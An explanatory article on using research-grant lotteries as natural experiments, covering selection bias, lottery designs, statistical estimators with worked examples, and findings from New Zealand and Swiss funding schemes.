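# Grant Lotteries as Natural Experiments: Measuring What Research Funding Changes

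## Why is it hard to tell what a research grant changes?

A research grant is money that a funder pays in advance for work whose results neither side can specify beforehand. Public agencies and private foundations usually choose whom to fund by peer review, in which other scientists read the proposals, score them and recommend the best. Since the 2010s, a small number of funders have used partial lotteries, in which reviewers screen the proposals and a random draw decides among those judged fundable. Most of these funders wanted a fairer procedure or less work for reviewers, but the draw also helps to measine what the money did. Because only chance separates the winners from the losers, anyone who follows both groups can estimate the grant's effect. Social scientists call this a natural experiment.

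To know whether its grants work, a funder has to know what happened because of them. Counting a grantee's achievements does not show this. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, imagine a scientist who, two years after a foundation's award, has trained three graduate students and published ten more articles. To credit the grant with any of this, the foundation would have to know what she would have achieved without it. Evaluators call this the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same researcher or project with the opposite funding decision. Without the grant, she might have found the money elsewhere or done the same work more slowly.

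Nobody can observe the same scientist both with and without the grant, so evaluators look to the applicants whom the funder turned down. The difficulty is that the funder turned them down for a reason. If reviewers have any skill, the researchers they chose would have done better than the others even if no money had changed hands. Selection bias is the name for this part of the difference between funded and unfunded applicants, the part that existed before the grant. The raw comparison adds it to the effect:

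raw difference = effect of the grant on those who received it + selection bias

Suppose that funded applicants go on to publish 10 papers each on average over five years, and unfunded applicants 6. The raw difference is 4 papers. Suppose also that the funded applicants would have published 9 papers each without the grant. The effect is then 10 − 9 = 1 paper, the selection bias is 9 − 6 = 3 papers, and a funder that reported the raw difference would overstate its achievement fourfold. In symbols, let Y₁ be a researcher's output with the grant, Y₀ the same researcher's output without it, and E an average over a group:

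E[Y₁ | funded] − E[Y₀ | unfunded] = (E[Y₁ | funded] − E[Y₀ | funded]) + (E[Y₀ | funded] − E[Y₀ | unfunded])

The first bracket on the right is the effect and the second is the selection bias. The funder's records supply both terms on the left but not E[Y₀ | funded], which appears in both brackets and is 9 in the example. The same records would also be consistent with a value of 6, which would mean an effect of 4 papers and no selection bias, or a value of 11, which would mean that the grant reduced its holders' output by one paper each.

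One response is to compare funded and unfunded applicants with the same education, career stage, field and earlier publications. This removes the bias that comes from those traits, but not the bias from things reviewers saw in the proposal that no database records, such as the quality of the idea. Another response is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the funded group's output over time with the change in the unfunded group's. *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), a review for UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, found that this was the most common approach among the evaluations it covered. The method removes the effect of any fixed gap between the groups, but it gives the wrong answer if reviewers favour people whose careers were already accelerating. More data and better statistics do not reliably fix such problems. *Where next for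 partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) cites work by researchers at social media platforms, who had billions of data points and could check their estimates against true experiments. They found that even the newest methods for drawing causal conclusions from observational data could miss the true effects.

A grant's effect on a researcher can also differ from its effect on her field. Suppose two applicants have much the same idea, and a grant lets one of them publish first. The grant has a large effect on her record but perhaps very little on the field, since the other applicant would have done the work anyway. Azoulay and Li therefore suggest that a funder interested in a whole area of research should compare fields that received money with similar fields that did not, instead of comparing individual applicants.

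### How a partial lottery works

If a random draw decides who gets the money, winners and losers would on average have done equally well without it, so selection bias, the second bracket above, is zero in expectation. Funders do not want to give grants to unqualified people, so they screen applicants first and randomise afterwards.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a German private funder independent of the car company, ran one of the early lotteries in a scheme called Experiment!, which funded bold and risky ideas in the life sciences, natural sciences and engineering. *Research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues, describes the scheme. Applicants sent in a short standardised proposal for up to €120,000 over at most 18 months. Foundation staff with doctorates in related disciplines drew up a shortlist, which a jury of eight to ten reviewers judged without knowing who had written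 the proposals. Eight calls brought 5,051 applications and 183 grants. The foundation had noticed that young researchers, women and niche disciplines did poorly in the jury's choices, and in 2017 it added a random draw after the quality check. Unsuccessful applicants did not learn whether the jury or the draw had eliminated them. The foundation intended this as a kindness, but it also means outsiders cannot work out from applicants' accounts which proposals entered the draw (the lottery pool).

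The funder's rules determine which proposals enter the pool, and in practice they take one of three forms. In a draw above a threshold, reviewers only sort proposals into fundable and not fundable, and every fundable proposal enters the pool. The Health Research Council of New Zealand and the British Academy work this way, according to the encyclopedia entry *Funding by lottery*. In a tie-break draw, reviewers rank the proposals, and the funder pays for them from the top down, drawing lots only among those it cannot tell apart at the point where the money runs out. In a draw with bypass, reviewers may fund the most outstanding proposals outright, and the remaining fundable proposals enter the draw. The same entry lists the Austrian Science Fund, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the Volkswagen Foundation as examples of this form.

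A hypothetical funding call shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 100 proposals arrive, reviewers consider 60 of them fundable, and the budget covers 20 grants.

| Form of draw | Funded outright by reviewers | In the lottery pool | Rejected by reviewers | Chance of winning in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above a threshold | 0 | 60, for 20 grants | 40 | 33% |
| Tie-break at the funding line | 16 | 10, for 4 grants | 74 | 40% |
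| With bypass | 5 | 55, for 15 grants | 40 | 27% |

A lottery determines funding for 60 proposals under the threshold rule, 55 with the bypass and only 10 in the tie-break. Reviewers decide the rest, so comparisons between funded and unfunded proposals in that group are still fully subject to selection bias. In the bypass example, comparing draw winners and losers therefore provides no information about the five proposals that reviewers liked best.

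The Swiss National Science Foundation has worked out the tie-break in the most detail. In *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021) use each proposal's reviews to estimate its expected rank and a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true rank given how uncertain the scores are. They place a provisional funding line where the budget runs out. Proposals of similar quality whose intervals overlap that line go into the draw. More uncertainty near the line therefore puts more proposals in the draw, and there would be no draw if the scores separated the proposals cleanly.

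Published accounts disagree on which form of lottery is most common. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes most existing lotteries, including the Volkswagen Foundation's, as draws among everything above a threshold. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, describe the usual design as three tiers: fund, draw and reject. Some of the disagreement is over labels, so an evaluator has to check the rules of the particular call rather than rely on its label.

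The border of the pool is also more precise than the reviewers' judgements that set it. Using real review scores from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss foundation, Goldberg and colleagues found that changing a single review by one point could change an applicant's probability of selection by more than 0.3 under existing lottery designs. They propose a lottery in which the probability of selection rises gradually with the score. But Feliciani, Luo and Shankar (2024), in *Funding lotteries for research grant allocation*, knew of no lottery that gave proposals in the same pool unequal chances. They also knew of no funder that had run a full lottery, which uses no reviewers. The science journalist Daniel Greenberg proposed a full lottery in 1998, arguing that peer review was expensive and could barely separate the proposals near the funding line.

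Most funders have never awarded grants by lottery. The main alternative for studying their grants is a cutoff study, which economists call a regression-discontinuity study. It compares applicants scored just above the funding line (narrow winners) with applicants scored just below it (near misses). Cutoff studies are much more common than lottery studies because they need only the funder's old scores and decisions, with no change in how the funder works. However, they rely on the assumption that applicants a fraction of a point apart were about equally promising, whereas a lottery makes the two groups comparable by design.

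### Testing grants and testing procedures

People often confuse two experiments that are both called randomising research funding. The first randomly selects which applicants in a pool get grants, then measures the effect of the money by later comparing recipients with the other applicants. The second randomly assigns applications to either a lottery or a committee, then compares the sets of projects that the two procedures fund.

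The psychologist Dorothy Bishop suggested the second kind of experiment on her blog deevybee (2018). A funder such as the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, would randomly assign applicants for seed funding to either conventional evaluation by committee or a stream that used random allocation, to test whether peer review picks the best proposals. Stafford and colleagues worked out what such a trial would require at a large British health research programme. Proposals that met a minimum standard would be randomly assigned to a lottery or a committee, and the trial would compare the eventual benefit to patients from the two portfolios. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations, it would need 264 funded projects, or 1,320 applications at a success rate of 20 percent. A funder with 180 suitable applications a year would take 7.3 years to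 award the grants, and the final results would arrive around year 17.

A draw among applicants tests whether a grant changes anything, while a trial comparing a lottery with a committee tests which procedure funds the more productive portfolio. Neither experiment can replace the other. Suppose that a grant doubles the output of anyone who receives it. A lottery and a committee might then fund equally productive portfolios, and the trial would show no difference between them even though the grants had a large effect. Or suppose that grants add nothing, but committees are good at spotting people who will succeed regardless. The committee's portfolio would then look better than the lottery's, even though the grants had no effect.

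The two also differ in what a funder can learn without allocating any money. Stafford and colleagues point out that some effects of a lottery can be simulated. If a panel funds 10 of 100 fundable proposals, anyone can calculate what mix of applicants a random draw would have produced and compare it with the panel's actual choice. The effect of a grant can't be simulated this way, because nobody can calculate which papers an unfunded researcher would have written with the money. The designs do overlap, since the lottery arm of a procedure trial contains its own random draw, whose winners and losers could also be used in the experiment on grants.

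### Calls for experiments, and why few followed

The economist Pierre Azoulay called for experiments in *Research efficiency* (2012), a comment in *Nature* that urged scientists to "turn the scientific method on ourselves". Azoulay argued that reformers of scientific institutions should meet the standard of evidence that scientists apply to research results. Adrian Barnett, of Queensland University of Technology, connected this demand to lotteries. In *Funding by Lottery* (2016), Barnett wrote that a lottery amounts to a randomised trial of what funding does to a researcher's career, whereas earlier studies could not separate the effect of money from that of traits such as age and institution. Little came of these calls, so others kept repeating them. *We don't know how to fix science* (2021), published in Works in Progress, complained that popular reforms, such as funding people instead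 of projects, had no strong evidence behind them. A Brookings paper (2023) observed that the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research funder, had yet to embrace experiments on its own practices. When UKRI's review appeared in April 2024, randomised trials were still among the less used methods, which evaluators had applied mostly to innovation programmes.

This is partly because for a long time there were hardly any lotteries to study. In 2016, Barnett could name only one agency that used one, and by early 2025 there were about a dozen worldwide. Funders feared looking foolish. A staff member at an Australian agency told Barnett and his colleagues that a lottery "would make it look like we don't know what we're doing". Even funding chiefs who had pioneered lotteries said in Times Higher Education's *Reputation risks of lotteries for research grants inhibit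 funders* (2021) that the savings were negligible and the risks to reputation considerable.

Azoulay and Li add a political reason. A careful evaluation may give critics of the budget evidence to use against it, while a well-chosen success story is much less risky. They suspect that routine experimentation would need a mandate from political institutions.

Even a willing funder would face the remaining obstacles. The first lotteries were mostly in small schemes with small budgets, so their applicant pools were also small. Funders do not routinely collect information on what happens to rejected applicants, who are needed for comparison. Barnett and his colleagues were already following the applicants in New Zealand's draw, but he thought it might take at least a decade for the data to show meaningful differences.

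## How does a lottery yield an estimate of a grant's effect?

A draw makes winners and losers comparable only among the proposals that entered it. The analysis therefore begins by identifying those proposals from the funder's decision records, and an error in reading the records affects the final estimate.

It helps to define at the outset exactly what the estimate should measure. Stafford and colleagues do this with a checklist borrowed from clinical trials. It covers the population, the two conditions being compared, the outcome, the figure that summarises the difference (such as a difference in means or a ratio), and how to handle later events that complicate the comparison, such as a change of career or money from another source. They also want the analyst to declare the outcome measure in advance, because a researcher's record offers many possible outcomes, and an analyst who picks one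 after seeing the data can often find one on which the winners did better.

### Rebuilding the draw from the funder's records

An analyst needs the review panel's records to find out which grants were decided by the draw, because a list of funded and unfunded proposals mixes the results of the draw with the decisions of reviewers. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), for example, has panels sort applications into bands in its Pushing the Frontiers scheme, and uses a draw only around the funding cutoff. A successful application may therefore owe its grant to its band or to chance. As NERC (2025) points out in an analysis of the scheme, the draw cannot remove any bias in the banding.

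With those records, the analyst can identify the lottery pool and exclude the other proposals. In the earlier example of a draw with bypass, reviewers funded 5 of 100 proposals outright, rejected 40 and left 55 to a draw for 15 grants. Suppose that a grant always adds one paper, and that without a grant, researchers in the pool publish 4 papers each, the top five 9 each and the rejected applicants 2 each. The 15 draw winners then average 5 papers and the 40 draw losers average 4, which gives the correct effect of 1. Including the five bypass awards raises the funded average to 6.25 and the apparent effect to 2.25. Also including the rejected applicants lowers the unfunded average to 3 and raises the apparent effect to 3.25. Winners who later turn the grant down still count as winners, because they decided after the draw and removing them would make the two groups different again.

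Next the analyst records each proposal's chance of winning. In a simple draw, this is the number of awards divided by the number of entries. The chance depends on the other entries as well as on the proposal. In an illustration by Goldberg and colleagues, two candidates drawing for one award each have a chance of one half, which falls to one third when a third candidate joins. Some funders may add rules, such as a quota for each discipline or a budget that stops the draw when the money runs out. The analyst can then program the rules, run the draw thousands of times on the actual list of entries, and count how often each proposal wins. The same approach works for lotteries in which the odds rise with the score.

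The funder sets these chances in a lottery, but studies without one have to estimate them. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* compares successful and unsuccessful candidates for a British award using propensity score weighting, a method that predicts each candidate's probability of success from recorded traits. Like other comparisons based on such traits, it can miss anything else that influenced the selectors.

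The last step before looking at outcomes is to check that winners and losers were similar before the draw. *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2019) shows the kind of gap to look for, in a Swiss programme where a committee picked the winners. Before applying, the eventual winners had published fewer papers over five years than the other applicants (30.2 against 34.3), but in journals with a higher average impact factor (6.14 against 5.19), and more of them already held another grant (48 percent against 38). A fair draw would produce such gaps only by chance.

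Winners and losers can differ by chance, especially in small pools. If the analyst compares them on 20 unrelated traits, on average one will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level even when the draw was fair. An imbalance much larger than chance would plausibly produce suggests an error in the records, such as a bypass award recorded as a lottery win. For smaller imbalances, the analyst can adjust the comparison for earlier publications, provided she planned to do so before seeing the results.

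### Comparing winners and losers within each draw

Most funders run several draws, one for each panel or each yearly call, and the odds of winning differ from draw to draw. Comparing all the winners with all the losers across draws then gives a wrong estimate of the grant's effect, even though every draw was fair.

In a hypothetical example, Panel A has 40 proposals and 10 awards, and its researchers publish 4 papers each without a grant. Panel B has 20 proposals and 10 awards, and its researchers publish 8 papers each without a grant because people in their field publish more. In both panels a grant adds one paper.

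| | Proposals | Awards | Chance of winning | Winners' mean papers | Losers' mean papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 40 | 10 | 1/4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Panel B | 20 | 10 | 1/2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Both panels pooled | 60 | 20 | – | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The winners' pooled mean is (10 × 5 + 10 × 9) / 20 = 7, and the losers' is (30 × 4 + 10 × 8) / 40 = 5. The pooled comparison therefore gives an effect of 2 papers, twice the true effect of 1. Panel B supplies half of the winners but only a quarter of the losers, so its higher publication rate raises the winners' mean more than the losers'.

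The stratified difference in means avoids this. It compares winners with losers inside each draw and then averages the differences, giving each draw a weight in proportion to its size:

estimate = Σₛ (Nₛ / N) × (W̄ₛ − L̄ₛ)

Here s is a draw, Nₛ is the number of proposals in it, N is the number of proposals in all draws, and W̄ₛ and L̄ₛ are the mean outcomes of the winners and losers in draw s. In the example, the estimate is (40/60) × 1 + (20/60) × 1 = 1.

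Inverse-probability weighting reaches the same answer by another route. Each winner counts in inverse proportion to the chance of winning, and each loser in inverse proportion to the chance of losing:

estimate = (1/N) × Σᵢ [Zᵢ Yᵢ / pᵢ − (1 − Zᵢ) Yᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]

For proposal i, Yᵢ is the outcome, pᵢ is the chance of winning, and Zᵢ is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser. A winner in panel A had a one-in-four chance of winning, so it counts as four proposals, while a winner in panel B counts as two. The weighted mean for winners is (10 × 4 × 5 + 10 × 2 × 9) / 60 = 380/60, or about 6.33. Losers have a weight of 4/3 in panel A and 2 in panel B, so their weighted mean is (30 × 4/3 × 4 + 10 × 2 × 8) / 60 = 320/60, or about 5.33. The difference is again 1.

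When everyone in a draw has the same chance and the number of awards is fixed, the two formulas give the same estimate. Weighting is more general because it also works when each proposal has a different chance, but it gives improbable winners a large weight. Someone who won with a one-in-twenty chance counts as twenty proposals, so one unusually productive person in that position can change the estimate substantially. Neither formula works for a proposal whose chance was 0 or 1, because one of the denominators would be zero.

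The weights also matter if the grant helps some fields more than others. Many analysts would run a regression with a separate baseline for each panel. This weights each draw in proportion to Nₛ pₛ (1 − pₛ), so a draw of a given size gets more weight the closer its odds are to even. In the example, the weights become 60 and 40 percent instead of 67 and 33. If the grant added nothing in panel A and 3 papers in panel B, the size-weighted estimate would be 1.0 and the regression estimate 1.2. Both would be correct averages, but of different populations. Whether the effect varies between panels also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. One extra paper is a rate ratio (the winners' rate of publication divided by the losers') of 1.25 in panel A and 1.125 in panel B, so an effect that is constant on one scale varies on the other.

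### Re-running the draw on paper

In the example, every researcher in a panel was identical. Real researchers vary, and most of the grants may go by chance to people who would have done well over the next few years anyway. NERC met this problem when it looked for bias in its awards. It found slight evidence that the new scheme was less biased than earlier ones, but warned that the result depended strongly on how the randomisation had turned out.

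The analyst knows how the draw worked, so she can calculate how often luck alone would produce the difference she found. This method is called randomisation inference, and its basic form is Ronald Fisher's test. She first supposes that the grant changed nobody's output. Every researcher would then have published the same number of papers whichever way the draw went, so she can work out what the results of other draws would have been.

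Suppose that six proposals entered a draw for three grants. The winners published 5, 7 and 9 papers and the losers 2, 4 and 6, so the means are 7 and 4 and the difference is 3. There are 20 ways to choose three winners from six. Keeping the same six publication counts, the analyst checks every possible draw and finds two in which the winners are ahead by 3 or more and two in which they are behind by 3 or more. Luck alone would therefore produce a gap this large, in either direction, in 4 draws out of 20, which gives a p-value of 0.20. In a draw of this size the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 in 20, or 0.10, so no result could pass the 5 percent test. How large a pool must be to detect real effects reliably is a question of statistical power.

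Larger pools have too many possible draws to list, so a computer samples ten thousand or so. The two panels above allow about 157 trillion combinations. Each simulated draw has to follow the real rules, picking ten winners from panel A's forty and ten from panel B's twenty rather than twenty from all sixty. If teams apply together, each simulated draw must also select or reject the whole team. This can matter a lot. In the Swiss programme, the 255 applications had an average of 4.19 members each. If a draw had decided among them, it would have decided 255 cases, and treating each member as a separate draw would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

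The same procedure gives a range for the effect. To test an effect of 2 papers, the analyst subtracts 2 from every winner's count and repeats the simulation. The analyst tests other values the same way, and those not rejected at the 5 percent level form a 95 percent confidence interval. The method assumes that the grant adds the same number of papers for everyone, which is rarely exactly true. But it needs no assumption about how publications are distributed, which is useful when most people publish a little and a few publish a great deal.

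Economists have used the method on cash lotteries. *Liquidity Constraints, Cash Windfalls, and Entrepreneurship* (2023) studies Taiwanese households that won lottery prizes. As a placebo test, it randomly reassigns the prizes among the households, reclassifies the big winners accordingly, and estimates the effect again. It concludes that chance does not explain the original results. *Fisher's Randomization Test for Causality with General Types of Treatments* (2025) extends the test to treatments that come in different amounts, which a funder would need if its grants varied in size. It reanalyses a survey of lottery players and calculates a separate p-value for each year after the win. It also calculates how closely an unrecorded trait would have to track both prize size and later earnings to explain the result away. A funder with gaps in its records could use the same calculation to see how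 much the missing information would have to matter to explain away its own result.

### When losers find the money elsewhere

So far we have compared all the winners with all the losers, including losers who later found money. This comparison measures the effect of winning the draw, which statisticians call the intention-to-treat effect. Some losers will win equivalent money from another funder or succeed when they resubmit the proposal. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* notes that scientists often need several grants at once, yet programme officers credit research output directly to the grants they awarded. The more money the losers find, the less the two groups differ in funding, and the smaller the measured effect will be, even if money matters a great deal.

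The correction is to divide by the difference that the draw made to funding:

effect of receiving the money = (winners' mean outcome − losers' mean outcome) / (share of winners with the money − share of losers with the money)

Suppose that winning the draw adds 1 paper on average, every winner takes the grant, and 20 percent of losers are funded anyway. The effect of receiving the money is then 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 papers. With 100 winners and 100 losers, 20 of the losers found money elsewhere. Because the draw was random, about 20 of the winners would also have done so if they had lost, so the draw made no difference to them. The winners' total gain of 100 papers must therefore have come from the other 80, an average of 1.25 papers each, although we can't identify those 80 individually.

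Dropping the losers who found money elsewhere, or counting them among the funded, would bring back selection bias, because people who find other money are probably stronger researchers. Suppose that the 20 people in each group who can find other money publish 8 papers whatever the source of their funding, and that the other 80 publish 5.25 with a grant and 4 without. The winners average 5.8 papers and the losers 4.8, a difference of 1, as before. Dropping the funded losers raises the difference to 5.8 − 4 = 1.8, and regrouping everyone by whether they had money raises it to about 2.2. Both figures overstate the true effect of the money on those who depended on the draw, which is still 1.25 papers.

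The best-known use of this division also began with a lottery. *Labour by Design* (2022), a survey of work by the economists David Card, Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens, describes how Angrist used the American draft lottery to study the effect of military service on earnings. Random numbers determined who was eligible for the draft, but some men enlisted whatever their number, and many with low numbers never served because of deferrals or failed screening tests. Angrist divided the difference in earnings between eligible and ineligible men by the difference in their rates of service, taking the earnings from one dataset and the service rates from another. A funder could also combine two sources, with publications from a bibliographic database and other income from a survey of applicants.

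The division requires more assumptions than estimating the effect of winning the draw. The draw must affect output only through the money. That fails if losers spend months rewriting proposals instead of doing research, or if a win brings prestige that leads to other opportunities. Nobody can get the money only because they lost, as would happen if a researcher who would have turned down this grant lost and accepted a similar one elsewhere. One person's result must not change another's output, which spillovers within a department or field could violate. The losers' other money must also be equivalent to the grant. If it was half as large, and output rises in proportion to money, the 20 percent count as only 10 percent and the estimate is 1 / 0.9 = 1.11. If the other money was equivalent but 5 percent of the winners declined their grants, the denominator would be 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 and the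 estimate 1.33.

An evaluation should report both effects, since a funder may want either. The effect of winning the draw is what the scheme added, given that other funders exist. The effect of receiving the money is closer to what a scientist would want to know about grants in general. The division scales the uncertainty along with the estimate, so it does not make weak evidence stronger. For example, an interval of 0.2 to 1.8 papers becomes 0.25 to 2.25.

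### Repeat applicants, missing researchers and knowledge of the draw

Some researchers enter more than one draw, which complicates measuring a grant's effect on their careers. The Swiss data contain 775 applicants and 1,060 applicant-application pairs. A researcher who enters three draws at odds of one third has a 70 percent chance of winning at least once, against 33 percent for someone who enters once. If the analyst compares people who ever won with people who never did, frequent applicants will be overrepresented among the winners. The cleanest solution is to classify each person by the result of the first draw they entered and to treat any later win as funding obtained later. The analyst can also use every entry, comparing each one only with others in the same draw, as long as the uncertainty calculation accounts for people who appear more than once.

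Winning a draw may also help a researcher win later grants. The Research on Research Institute, an international alliance of funders and universities, reports in *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true* that researchers who win funding early in their careers are more likely to win it again. An analyst who adjusts for later grants to compare people with equal funding would then remove part of the effect she is trying to measure. Adjusting for grants that people held before the draw is harmless.

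Leaving people out of the analysis can distort an estimate as much as choosing the wrong comparison group. Ayoubi and colleagues matched their applicants with scientists who had not applied, and they required those scientists to have published at least once in the five years from the application year onwards. In a lottery study, a filter like this could hide the main result. Suppose 10 of 100 winners and 20 of 100 losers leave research and publish nothing, while everyone who stays publishes 5 papers. Researchers who leave should be counted as having zero papers, so the winners average 4.5 papers and the losers 4. The grant added half a paper per person by keeping people in research. If the study counts only people who published, both groups average 5 and the effect disappears.

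Some researchers can't be traced because they changed their names or share one with a dozen other authors. The analyst can still work out the range of possible effects. Suppose that all the winners are traceable and average 5 papers, that 10 percent of the losers are missing, and that the remaining losers average 4. If nobody publishes more than 20 papers, the true mean for all losers lies between 3.6 (if every missing person published nothing) and 5.6 (if every missing person published 20). The effect of the grant is therefore between −0.6 and 1.4 papers. These limits are extreme cases, but they show that failing to trace a modest share of researchers can leave it unclear whether the grant raised or lowered the number of papers.

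Grant applicants know whether they got the money, unlike patients in a placebo-controlled drug trial. They may also know that chance decided it, and this can affect how they respond. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu, Choy, Clarke and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants to New Zealand's Explorer Grants, which the country's Health Research Council allocates by lottery. A quarter of the respondents thought the lottery inappropriate for these grants, and winners supported it more than losers did. Questionnaires are therefore a risky way to measure outcomes, since the result of the draw can influence the answers. Publication counts are safer, particularly if whoever compiles them does not know who won.

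Knowledge of the draw can also change the grant's effect. Colleagues and hiring committees may respect an award less if they know it came from a lottery. Stafford and colleagues list this stigma as a possible harm and warn that it would be hard to measure. But a losing applicant who learns that reviewers considered the proposal fundable may be more willing to try again than one who hears only that it failed. A lottery therefore measures the combined effect of the money and what people are told about how it was awarded. If part of a normal grant's value is the committee's endorsement, a lottery grant may help a career less than the same sum awarded by a committee.

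### What applying does by itself

Everyone in a lottery pool has applied, so comparing winners with losers misses any effect that writing the application had on both. The Swiss study suggests that this effect could be large. SINERGIA, a Swiss National Science Foundation programme, funds teams from different institutions. The teams requested an average of 1.67 million francs per application. Ayoubi and colleagues took applications in science, medicine and engineering from 2008 to 2012 and matched each applicant with a similar scientist who had not applied, drawn from a pool of 25,715 scientists at Swiss universities. They used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' output changed from the five years before the application to the five years after.

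Applying was associated with an increase of 0.43 in the logarithm of the number of papers, with a 95 percent interval of 0.36 to 0.49. In *Simply Applying for a Competitive Grant is a Win* (2018), a summary for a wider audience, the three economists describe this as 43 percent more papers. Applicants also published in journals with an impact factor about 7 percent higher, though their papers drew fewer citations, perhaps because they had moved into fields where they were not yet known. Winning the grant added only 0.034 to the logarithm of papers, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.12, but it made team members 17 percentage points more likely to publish together. The economists think that planning a project benefits researchers whether or not they receive the money, and that SINERGIA's light paperwork may have helped because most of the effort of applying went into the science.

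The finding is weaker evidence than a lottery would give, because nobody assigned scientists to apply. People may apply when they have a promising idea and intend to stay in research, and publication records show neither. The study's figures give some reason for suspicion, because more than half of the 0.43 comes from a fall of 0.25 among the scientists who did not apply, while the applicants rose by about 0.18. The gap is also much smaller in plain averages. Applicants went from 32.5 papers to 37.6 and the others from 30.6 to 30.4, a relative gain of about 16 percent. Logarithms give more weight to people who publish little, so the larger figure may partly reflect non-applicants whose research was winding down. Ayoubi and colleagues concede that selection may have inflated the effect, but they believe it did not change the effect's direction. The comparison of winners with losers has a similar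 limitation, because a committee chose the winners.

If applying for a grant itself raises output, a funding scheme may have an effect even when a lottery finds no difference between winners and losers. Suppose that a researcher would publish 30 papers without applying, that applying adds 5, and that winning adds 1 more. Winners then publish 36 papers and losers 35. Comparing the two groups correctly gives the effect of the grant as 1 paper, but it leaves out the 5 papers that the scheme added for every applicant. If writing proposals takes time from research, as critics of grant competitions argue, the comparison leaves out that loss too, because winners and losers both wrote proposals.

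To measure the effect of applying, a funder would have to randomise something before researchers apply. Bendiscioli and colleagues suggest experiments in which funders vary the messages they send to potential applicants. A funder could invite a random half of eligible researchers to apply, then follow everyone, whether or not they applied. The invitation would serve as the draw. Dividing the difference in output between the two halves by the difference in their application rates would give the effect of applying on researchers who applied because they were invited. That figure would include the effect of any grants they won, so the funder would also need a lottery among the applicants to separate the effect of winning a grant from that of applying.

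### Which proposals the estimate covers

A lottery estimates a grant's average effect over the proposals in the pool, which are those that reviewers found fundable but did not fund outright. If reviewers become stricter about what counts as fundable, the pool changes and the average effect may change with it, even if grants work as before. Stafford and colleagues also doubt that results from one funder's scheme apply to another's, even where the typical applicants look alike, because funders draw on different groups of researchers. Merle Jacob, a research policy scholar who reviewed their article, added that the people who apply may not represent those who could have applied.

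Reweighting can close part of such a gap. The households in the Taiwanese study were older and more likely to be married than the general population, but the differences became much smaller once the analysis gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of household. A funder could similarly reweight its lottery pool to match all its applicants in age, field and earlier publications. This works only if funding has similar effects on proposals that are similar in those traits. That may not hold for the outright winners, because reviewers set them apart for something special they saw in them.

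In the call with 100 proposals, the draw decided 15 of the 20 grants, and each of those added one paper. The average over all 20 grants also depends on the effect of the five that reviewers funded outright. If those five researchers would have found the money anyway and gained nothing from this grant, the average is 0.75 papers. If their projects most needed the grant and each gained 5 papers, the average is 2. The funder cannot determine from the draw which figure is closer to the truth, because no comparable proposal went unfunded by chance.

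## What have grant lotteries found so far?

The clearest lottery-based test of a grant's effect comes from New Zealand, and it was inconclusive. The British Academy runs a much larger lottery, but its early results concern who applies and who wins. Evaluators of Austria's 1000 Ideas programme claim more than either, but mostly from comparisons that don't use the lottery.

### The New Zealand trial

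The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013. The grants pay for early-stage health research that might transform a field but lacks the supporting data that the council's other schemes require. Each grant is worth NZ$150,000, about US$100,000, for up to two years. The grants make up 2 percent of the council's annual funding.

*The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* describes the council's procedure. Applicants submit six pages, which panels read without knowing who wrote them. Four panels of three people assess the proposals: two for biomedical research, one for clinical research and one for public health. Each member votes yes or no on whether the idea is viable and could transform its field. Proposals with at least two yeses enter the lottery pool, and none can be funded without going through the lottery. The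 council gives each proposal in the pool a random number in Microsoft Excel and funds them from the smallest number upwards until the budget runs out.

| Year | Applications | Rejected by panels | In the lottery pool | Funded | Lost the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
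| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 394 | 308 | 86 | 56 | 30 |

The lottery provides less information than its 86 proposals suggest. In 2016 and 2018 the council funded every proposal in the pool, so chance played no part in those 19 awards. In the other years, the chance of winning ranged from 3 in 17 to 11 in 13. Nearly half of the losers applied in 2013, when there were only three winners, so winners and losers have to be compared within each year, where small and lopsided draws provide little information. The information from each draw is proportional to winners × losers / entries. This adds up to 12.8 over the seven years, about the same as for a single draw that split 51 proposals evenly between winners and losers.

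Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used the lottery to compare researchers who won funding with those who did not. They followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. They counted people, while the table counts applications, so the totals may differ. Funded researchers published at 95 percent of the rate of unfunded researchers (rate ratio 0.95, 95 percent credible interval 0.67 to 1.39). The rate ratio for citations was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43).

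These figures are too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile effect of the grants. Suppose an unfunded researcher publishes four papers a year, or about 15 over 3.8 years. The interval for publications then allows a funded researcher anything from 10 papers to 21. A gain of 20 percent, or three extra papers, would probably please the council, but the results cannot separate it from no gain or from an equally large loss. With this much uncertainty, the estimated ratio would have had to reach about 1.44 for its interval to exclude 1. Detecting a 20 percent gain reliably would have required several times as many researchers. The results do make a very large effect, such as a doubling of output, unlikely.

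The Swiss SINERGIA study also found little difference in output between winners and losers. Its interval was less than a quarter as wide as New Zealand's on a logarithmic scale, but its estimate may contain selection bias because a committee chose the winners.

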